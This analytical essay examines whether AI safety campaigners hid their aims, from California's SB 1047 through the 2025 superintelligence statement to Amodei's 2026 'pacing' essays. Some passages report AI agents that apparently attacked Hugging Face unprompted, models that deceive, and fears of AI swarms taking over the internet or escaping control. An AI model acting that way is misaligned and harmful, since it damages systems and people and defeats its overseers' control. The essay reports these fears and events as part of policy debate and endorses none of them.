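The Center had also published the extinction statement of May 2023, but that did not call for a halt. The Future of Life Institute fits the Speaker test better, because it had demanded a halt and now supported SB 1047. In its letter to the Judiciary Committee, it asked for a broader bill, without the $500 million damage threshold.

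Wiener complained that opponents dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers". He wrote that the legislation did not focus on existential risks of the "Terminator" kind, whatever people thought of them. He told Lovely the same thing, as did the leaders of Encode Justice and the economic group, who said they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction. But after the bill failed, Astral Codex Ten described it as an attempt to reduce the risk of "existential catastrophes". Both descriptions fit the bill's text, since an AI that killed everyone would cause mass casualties. But a voter who had heard only Wiener's description might have been surprised by the one in Astral Codex Ten.

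Legislators had less reason to be surprised, because the Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April hearing named the Center's lobbying arm as a sponsor and cited both the extinction statement and the pause letter. The bill therefore passes the Disclosure test, at least for the people who voted on it.

### Objections to the text

Lofgren's main objection was that the bill rested on too little evidence. In her letter of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. She said developers had no standard tests that could establish with confidence whether a model might cause critical harm, yet the bill would make them liable on the basis of such tests. She saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but plenty that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. She also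 feared that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what others did with them.

Wiener replied that waiting for complete standards would mean never passing a law. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models, and that California was considering separate bills on deepfakes and discrimination. His evidence supports testing for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't answer Lofgren's point that the tests were immature.

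NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a group of industry associations, called the harms the bill targeted "entirely theoretical". Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI warned that regulating how companies develop models, instead of how people use them, would hamper innovation. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill, predicted that it would not stifle progress. Because the bill never took effect, nobody could test either prediction.

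Some of the most repeated criticisms misdescribed the text. Brookings examined four:

- **Proof of safety.** Critics claimed that developers would have to prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The drafts asked for reasonable assurance and stated that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".
- **Prison.** Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Perjury in California requires a statement that the person knows to be false.
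- **The "kill switch".** The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI, because developers can't recall copies they have released. Brookings found this case less clear, since the wording was ambiguous until the August amendments.
- **Small companies.** Opponents said the bill would burden start-ups and academics, although almost none of them could spend $100 million on a model.

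Brookings thought the first of these errors probably helped remove the reasonable assurance standard. Its own summary also wrongly says that after the amendments the attorney general could sue only when harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text put that limit on civil penalties, not on injunctions.

These corrections do not refute the worry about open-source AI. Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder if juries decided that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Determined users could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A person could oppose SB 1047 because of its effect on open release without suspecting anyone's motives.

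### Objections to the motives

Chau's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, claimed that SB 1047 would harm research to ease the "baseless, non-empirical concerns" of billionaires who feared human extinction and funded the Center for AI Safety. This argument against the bill works only if preventing extinction was the sole reason for it. Someone who thinks the fear of extinction is absurd might still want companies to check whether their models can help terrorists make a virus.

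Chau presented his attack as saying more bluntly what Lofgren had implied. But the only objections in the passage he quoted from her were weak evidence, harm to open-source development, arbitrary thresholds and the case for federal action. In her August letter, she had told Wiener she was confident of his good intentions. Even Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm that led much of the campaign against the bill, assured Wiener that it did not doubt his wish to protect Californians.

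Chau also wrote in From the New World that when the bill ran into opposition, its backers began to present it as a measure against bioterrorism instead of one to slow AI research. Such a shift would support the motte-and-bailey charge, but the bill's drafts contradict his account. The March version already listed biological weapons among the harms it aimed to prevent, months before the summer campaign against the bill. MIRI did say that people at other safety organisations privately agreed with it but gave the public a "watered-down version", which gives Chau some support for a broader suspicion. But MIRI named no organisation, so its remark cannot show that SB 1047's sponsors were among them.

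Ball blamed the influence of "doomers" for the bill, but he rejected the idea that the whole AI safety movement opposed progress. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quoted after the veto, he described AI safety advocates in general as "pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation" and as long-term friends of people who want technology to transform the world. He feared they might now change. More than a hundred members of the actors' union had backed SB 1047, and Ball thought they did so because they disliked AI and that they had little interest in catastrophic risk.

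### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected chiefly to regulating models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and would have imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

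Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not mention extinction or question anyone's motives. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the day of the veto he enlisted experts to help the state. Lofgren commended the veto and repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data.

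Some of the bill's supporters in turn questioned their opponents' motives. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander dismissed Newsom's reasons as insincere and suggested that he owed favours to rich opponents of the bill, such as the investor Ron Conway. Alexander also doubted that anyone really opposed SB 1047 for leaving out small models. But the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued in the spring that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Even if Conway influenced the veto, that would not settle whether a model's size is a good measure of its danger.

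### When motives should count

The best argument for considering the backers' beliefs is that a law's effects depend on who enforces and amends it. SB 1047 relied on phrases such as "unreasonable risk", and its list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms" of comparable severity. It also required courts to interpret it liberally. An attorney general who feared extinction might have treated an ordinary new model as an unreasonable risk, while one worried about political misinformation might have tried to stretch "grave harms" to cover it.

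State officials would also have updated the computing thresholds every year and issued guidance, and the bill's advocates would have been well placed to advise them. Later legislators could have restored the April draft's ban on risky training. That draft is better evidence of what the sponsors wanted than their opinions about extinction are. A critic could reasonably fear that the moderate final text was only the part the sponsors could get passed in 2024.

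The reply is that companies would have had to follow the bill's text, whatever Hendrycks believed. A company that spent $80 million training a model would have been exempt, because officials could change the computing threshold but could adjust the cost threshold only for inflation. The final version required developers only to consider official guidance, whereas the April draft would have required them to follow it. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved new regulations and guidance. Only one seat was reserved for an expert in AI safety, and others were reserved for the AI industry and the open-source community. Restoring the training ban would have required another vote of both houses and the signature of Governor Newsom, who had just vetoed a milder bill.

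The bill's backers also had different motives. They included people who feared extinction, actors who feared losing work, a group that wanted public computing power, and Elon Musk, who ran an AI company. Anthropic came to view the bill favorably after Wiener accepted some of the amendments it had proposed. If a bill has the aims of everyone who supports it, SB 1047 was meant both to hold AI back and to help it grow.

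Motives therefore matter most where a law leaves officials wide discretion. They were a good reason to examine "unreasonable risk" and "other grave harms" closely and to ask who would appoint the board, but not to assume that the final bill contained a halt, since its text had none.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which drew on a report from the experts Newsom had enlisted. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and revives CalCompute. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown rule, compulsory audits and ban on risky releases. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. He and Wiener presented it as a way to make AI safer while the industry kept growing.

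The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, made a similar case for their bill, which also requires safety plans and incident reports. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

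Opponents again questioned the sponsors' aims. When Bores ran for Congress, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target and called his bill ideological and politically motivated. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, alleged a commercial motive rather than a secret wish to stop AI. He accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of using fear to win rules that suited it.

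California's companies kept releasing frontier models after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. This is evidence against the prediction that any state safety law would drive the industry out or halt it. It is weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have required much more. It also doesn't show that SB 53 helped the companies grow, as the pro-growth argument would predict, because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without the law. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

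## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its pause letter. The statement has a short paragraph of context, followed by a single sentence for people to sign. That sentence calls for a ban on superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. More than 700 people had signed by the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The institute later counted 134,015 signatures.

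### What people signed

The context paragraph begins with the hope that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The institute then warns that leading companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. It wants to publicize how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". That is a mild position, since it includes anyone who would prefer superintelligence in 2045 to 2030.

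The sentence that people signed is stronger. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", so a company could not legally build it even in a sealed laboratory. The prohibition is "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Even if both conditions were met, nobody would have to lift the ban. The institute named no end date, enforcer or legal test for superintelligence.

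Only the context paragraph praises AI tools, so strictly speaking, signatories agreed only to the ban. The institute wrote both the paragraph and the ban, and passes the Speaker test. Many signatories also made both claims in their own words. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted people to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases, but not to build machines that are smarter than humans and that nobody can control.

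Moore's comment comes from the launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the campaign's page for supporters, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, includes a suggested post that calls to "ban the reckless development of superintelligence", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the heading "Superintelligence Moratorium". Russell's description is hard to accept, because a rule that stops everyone from developing something until they meet certain conditions is a moratorium. Still, the announcement's title contains the word "prohibition", so he can hardly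 have hidden the demand.

### Tools and superintelligence

According to the institute's announcement, the signatories want secure innovation through controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, defended this distinction in a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047. Shapira published the debate as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark complained that people in Congress think they can only choose between more AI and less. He described two paths. One leads to ever better tools, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The other leads to a superintelligence that replaces people.

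A text can therefore support both progress and a ban, as long as they apply to different systems. AlphaFold is easy to distinguish from a machine that outperforms all humans at every cognitive task. General-purpose models are harder to classify, because a chemist can use one as a tool while a company treats it as a step towards superintelligence. A law could set the boundary in at least four places.

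| The line depends on | What stays legal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models that people still beat at many cognitive tasks | Developers learn what a model can do only after training it |
| Breadth | Programs for one job, such as AlphaFold | Many useful chatbots are general |
| Computation used in training | Models below a set amount | Better methods keep reducing the amount that a given ability requires |
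| Control | Any AI that its developer can show to be controllable | A controllable superintelligence would count as a tool |

The statement defines superintelligence by ability, meaning how well a system performs. The announcement combines breadth with control in its promise of "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems". Applying these tests to the same model can produce different results.

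In the debate, Ball imagined such a model, a GPT-7 that solves long-standing mathematical problems, speeds up many sciences, and reasons about law and writes code better than any human. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous, but he asked how it could not count as superintelligent. A law broad enough to cover it would ban a system that he thinks would do a great deal of good. A law that banned only systems better than humans at essentially every task might allow it, but would also allow a system that speeds up AI research, which Tegmark considers one of the main routes to losing control.

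The distinction makes the institute's two claims consistent, but it does not show that a ban would leave AI development at full speed. That depends on how far below superintelligence a cautious government would stop companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, expected any reasonable ban to leave AI development largely alone for the next few years. In his post on the statement, he pointed out that its loudest opponents didn't expect anyone to build superintelligence in that time.

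### Ball's objection

In September 2025, Ball told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, though he doubted it would have godlike powers. He worried more about companies or governments gaining too much power than about AI escaping control. He thought early rules could lock society into solving the wrong problem, so he preferred small measures that people would be unlikely to regret. After AI models improved at reasoning, he supported SB 53.

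His objection to the statement has four steps:

1. Nobody can establish that a superintelligence is safe by theory alone. Researchers have to build at least large parts of one and test it in confinement.
2. If the law forbids everyone from building it, governments must authorise someone to do that research.
3. A ban has to cover the whole world to work, so the authorised group would hold a global monopoly, perhaps as a cartel of governments.
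4. The signatories never agreed to such a monopoly, so a campaign that displays their names gives "a false appearance of consensus".

This is why he called the statement a "prelude". The Marketing AI Institute quotes him as calling a government monopoly "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He pointed out that governments already have armies and police.

The first step is plausible but not certain. Tegmark noted in the debate that American law makes a company calculate a reactor's risk of meltdown before it starts building. Engineers can calculate that risk because they understand the physics and have run other reactors. Nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligence, though researchers could learn something from weaker systems. Ball said only that researchers must build superintelligence "to some extent".

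The next two steps are weaker. Governments could license several competing laboratories and inspect them all, which would concentrate power less than a single project would. Many countries also ban human cloning without any world body that clones people. But nobody has promised to lift those bans once cloning is safe, and Ball worries about that kind of promise. He wrote that he would have stayed silent if the institute had said "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, because he had assumed that the institute added the release conditions to win over people like Ball.

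The fourth step has good support. Tegmark agreed in the debate that people had signed for many reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security, while religious leaders feared for human dignity. Ball predicted that a regulator answerable to such a coalition would block harmless models because they might eliminate jobs. The signatures can be sincere and still be poor evidence of agreement on how to enforce a ban.

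Ball and Tegmark also disagree about the danger. Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. By the break-even formula, even a delay that removed all of that risk would be worth at most 0.01% of the benefits. Tegmark thought that without regulation, people were more than 90% likely to lose control. Losing control is a broader outcome than the one Ball estimated, but that explains little of the difference between their numbers.

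Ball's own record is relevant to the Disclosure test. He told Wiblin that he had entered AI policy to defend open-source AI because he feared concentrated power. In public he talked more about innovation because those arguments suited the debate at the time. He also believed the arguments he made in public, and he volunteered the admission, so this was not deception. Anyone who excuses Ball should also excuse a safety advocate who fears extinction but talks to hospitals about reliability.

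Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 as head of strategic futures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). The foundation, a think tank, employed him when he criticised the statement. The new job is a reason to check his later arguments for bias, but it doesn't affect whether the four steps follow.

### Must a principle specify its enforcement?

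Raymond Arnold published *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* after reading Ball's "prelude" remark, which he thought raised a reasonable concern. He advised campaigners to state their stronger aims openly, for strategic as well as moral reasons. He expected humanity to need several careful, complicated decisions, and thought a few dozen leaders of countries and companies must understand the problem well enough to make them. A campaign that won one vote by blurring its aims would make the later decisions harder. He was less sure that the Future of Life Institute shared this view. He also asked people who agree with a simple statement but fear where it may lead to give those who wrote it some, but not unlimited, leeway.

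Mowshowitz defended the institute's silence about enforcement. He thought the statement would let people learn how many others oppose building superintelligence under present conditions, and that they could work out a policy afterwards. Scott Alexander made a similar case for stating values without a plan. Tegmark compared the statement to early calls for a ban on child labour, whose supporters had not yet defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice.

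Mowshowitz also argued that if the only alternative to a global monopoly is to let companies build superintelligence as soon as they can, then Ball's own policy would also be unpleasant to sign. This is a fair point about the burden of proof. But a principle settles little if its supporters would reject every practical way to carry it out. A signatory who opposes both a world authority and inspections of data centres may have endorsed a ban that nobody could enforce.

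### A ban or a licence?

Tegmark came closer to a retreat than anyone in the earlier campaigns. When Ball objected in the Shapira debate that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence, Tegmark replied that no definition was necessary because the government could create an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system would not, for instance, help terrorists or escape control. Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban. Tegmark later repeated that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before people can control it. In his closing remarks, Ball noted how little time Tegmark had spent defending the statement itself.

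This exchange follows the sequence of a motte-and-bailey. But Tegmark can answer that he was explaining how the ban would work, because a licence nobody can get until they demonstrate control is a ban until then.

That answer is only partly right. The FDA lets companies create and test new drugs before it decides whether to approve them for sale, whereas the statement forbids development. The FDA also relies on its own experts and doesn't need the broad scientific consensus or public buy-in that the statement requires. Tegmark did say he would be very happy to start with one light rule, requiring companies to make a good case before launch that a system will not overthrow the American government. A listener could accept that rule and still reject the statement. But he called it a start, and the debate was about banning superintelligence, so his larger aim was clear to listeners.

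### The demand in full

MIRI, which Yudkowsky cofounded, has done what Arnold recommended. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The four lead writers work at MIRI and say the draft shows what the statement's prohibition "could look like in practice".

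The United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council, which other powers might join. No one could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model. Training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is one hundredth of the computing threshold in SB 1047 and is lower than the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

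The coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Governments would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to comply, and could then take stronger action to disrupt a project.

Most controversially, the draft would restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it necessary, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to match what now takes 10^24. Without limits on research, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

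Under the draft agreement, people could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the writers concede that the agreement would give up some beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry, surrender America's lead in AI and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They think the halt could last for decades.

Mowshowitz expected the ban he described to have almost no effect on AI development for several years, but the MIRI draft would stop the training of new frontier models as soon as it took effect. Scher and colleagues set the limit far below superintelligence because of uncertainty about which model would be dangerous. If their reasoning is right, the institute's phrase "rather than slowing down AI development" is true of specialised tools but false of general-purpose AI.

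The draft also partly confirms Ball's forecast. Within weeks of the statement, people who cited its tens of thousands of signatures had proposed a council led by two governments. They suggested the halt might end only after the world created a "globally-monitored AI development project". They argue that the present race is more likely to lead to tyranny, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good reason for a halt, but the question of who controls the technology would return once the global project began.

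Even so, MIRI, not the Future of Life Institute, wrote the draft agreement. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, signed the statement and gave feedback on the draft, but most signatories have no known connection with the draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement, so they do not claim a consensus for it.

The draft clearly passes the Disclosure test. People can reject MIRI's policy as dangerous or disproportionate, but they cannot fairly call it a hidden aim, because a legislator who reads the draft learns how long the halt might last, who would enforce it and what it would cost. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with mild steps, such as transparency between governments, but they publish the final stage alongside the first, so readers can see where those steps lead. They also defend the halt when they consider whether a shorter or cheaper plan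 would do. Malo Bourgon of MIRI presented the idea to a general audience in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

### Could anyone meet the release conditions?

The Future of Life Institute's first condition for lifting the prohibition is a scientific consensus that development "will be done" safely. This covers how developers behave as well as whether a safe method exists, since a scientist might think a method works and still doubt that a hurried company would use it. The institute did not specify how broad the consensus must be or which scientists count.

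Scher and colleagues offer conditions that are easier to check, though they leave the details open. They suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, agree that their methods work, and have strong controls against misuse. Researchers could build that record on weaker systems. But people who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that engineers get only one try at superintelligence may never accept it as enough.

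The second condition is strong public buy-in. One reader of Mowshowitz asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less for ever. This goes too far, since most people eventually accepted mobile phones. But they did so after using them, and the institute wants public support before anyone develops superintelligence. One argument for asking first, made by a signatory in *The perpetual technological cage*, is that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not its benefits.

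The institute's poll suggests that public buy-in is possible. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans surveyed thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If they meant it, meeting the first condition, scientific agreement, would help meet the second, public buy-in. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence is much less informative. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo, and the other 95% presumably includes people who were undecided or wanted modest regulation.

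The signatories seem to disagree about whether the conditions can be met. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", as if he expected people to get there. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that humans could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, no evidence could satisfy the first condition, so the prohibition would be permanent.

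A permanent ban would not contradict the institute's promise of health and prosperity, because that promise was only about tools. But campaigners could no longer defend the ban as a delay, and would have to argue that the danger justifies giving up all the benefits of a safe superintelligence. A campaigner who privately believes the conditions can't be met, but tells legislators that the ban is temporary, would fail the Disclosure test. Fry would pass, because he gave his reason in the launch announcement.

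Governments could also end a ban without meeting its conditions. Scher and colleagues imagine leaders who suspect that a secret project is close to building a superintelligence and must decide whether to abandon the agreement and build one first. If they abandoned it, development would resume because they feared a rival, even if scientists still could not show that development was safe.

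## Anthropic's optimism and its call to slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published some of the most hopeful predictions about AI and one of the best-known calls to slow it down. He made both in long essays under his own name, so he meets the Speaker test. His critics say that someone who feared AI as much as he claims would not run a company that keeps building it. They seldom say that his predictions contradict his call to slow down.

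### Two essays, two years apart

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He expected it to speed up the most important discoveries in biology tenfold or more, because a few inventive people make most of them and could often have made them sooner. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

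In the essay, Amodei mainly sketched what success might look like. Where he recommended a policy, he wanted democracies to scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. He also shared some of the accelerationists' complaints. He listed nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear had held back, and thought bureaucracy slowed clinical trials unnecessarily.

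Yet he stated the risks in his opening lines. He wrote that people took him for a "doomer" because he talked about risks so much, and that he did so because little else stood in the way of a very good future. He expected to keep talking mostly about risks, partly because companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. In January 2026 he published a second long essay, about the dangers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted his warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

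Amodei first called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He again wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but said companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

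Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. By the break-even formula, a delay then would have been worth almost nothing because it would have barely changed the risk. By 2026 the models misbehaved in ways that researchers could study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, too, waiting is most useful once there is an advanced system to examine. But Amodei put no numbers on the risk, so readers cannot work out from his essay whether a year is too long or too short.

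The timing also suited his company. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023, when he saw no point in a pause. By September 2026 it was ahead, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), and a slowdown is more attractive to a leader than to a company trying to catch up. This is a reason to examine his argument closely, but he offered new evidence for the bolder claim, which someone using a motte-and-bailey does not do.

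Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, had already joined the two claims in the title of an October 2025 essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, so he could hardly have been hiding either. David Sacks responded to the essay by accusing Anthropic of using fear to win rules that suited it. His accusation treats the fear, not the optimism, as the pretence, as does the suspicion that the extinction statement was a marketing ploy.

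### What "pacing" asks for

Six weeks before Amodei's September essay, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Mowshowitz emphasized in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. He counted 1,224 signatures soon after its release, including Amodei's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. An early tally he reproduced suggests about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its AI lab DeepMind.

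Dean Ball, who had opposed both SB 1047 and the call to prohibit superintelligence, signed the letter as an OpenAI employee. He did not know whether anyone would ever need to slow AI down, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. Another OpenAI signatory told his accelerationist followers that he would fight any attempt to pause AI forever. A third, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. They could all sign because the letter asked only for what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it understated the danger.

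Amodei's essay asked for more than the letter did. He wanted companies to slow down now, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". They would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
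2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Yet on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause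 that included everyone. Until he answers, readers can't tell whether he hopes to reach the fourth level or included it only for completeness.

The word "pacing" is also ambiguous in a way that earlier campaigns mostly avoided. It can mean careful testing before a release or a worldwide slowdown in AI research, which makes it a possible Troll's Truism in Shackel's sense. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. So he and Amodei agreed on the word more than on the policy. Still, Amodei defined the term in his essay, and no critic has shown him defending the strong meaning by retreating to the weak one.

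### The replies in September

Sacks replied that companies afraid of superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. He wrote that demanding their preferred regulation first would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". Huang and Isaac collected this and similar reactions in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. Senator John Cornyn said that developers were free to slow down, but that their competitors would not. The companies give this concern about competitors as their main reason for wanting a rule that applies to everyone.

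An agreement among the companies would also face a legal obstacle, because competition law often forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. Amodei admitted that some kinds of coordination would therefore need the government's support. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to any exception to competition law and called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". Companies could hardly satisfy both him and Sacks, who wants them to agree among themselves.

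The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would have a similar effect, because new companies would struggle to pay for compliance with safety rules that large ones can easily afford. That could be true even if Amodei is sincere. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as California's did in SB 1047, but a start-up that hoped to compete at the frontier would still face the rules.

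Other critics questioned motives more directly. Vice President J.D. Vance's phrase "Trojan horse" suggests a concealed purpose. Sacks made a weaker claim when he told the companies to stop pretending their motive was "purely altruistic", since a motive can be partly commercial and still sincere. Shortly before Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia had said that AI companies stressed security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. Nvidia sells chips used to train frontier models, so Huang had a commercial interest in the dispute too.

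Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that AI companies did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example supports Sacks's point that a company can act alone. But a company that delays one product to fix it may still be racing to build the next, and its delay does not limit a less careful rival.

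### What Anthropic did

If a company can act alone, its conduct is a fair test of its words. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 points both ways.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or Amodei did |
|---|---|
| February to June | Held back its model Mythos |
| 24 February | Dropped its pledge to pause |
| 12 September | Called for AI companies to slow down |
| 22 September | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Told investors that it had delayed training a new model |
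| 9 November | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Began trading on the stock market |
| 30 November | Announced the training delay, a hold on some releases and a 14-day waiting period |

The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safety measures to a model's abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as requiring the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

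In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is harder to check than the old one. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's safeguards with the list it had published for each level of ability, but they can't see what its leaders believe. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how Amodei would discover he was wrong, or why he would then stop.

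Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay. The release does not look hypocritical, because Amodei had not called for a halt and had explicitly allowed technical progress to continue. But it does show that Anthropic's call for a slower industry did not immediately interrupt its own products.

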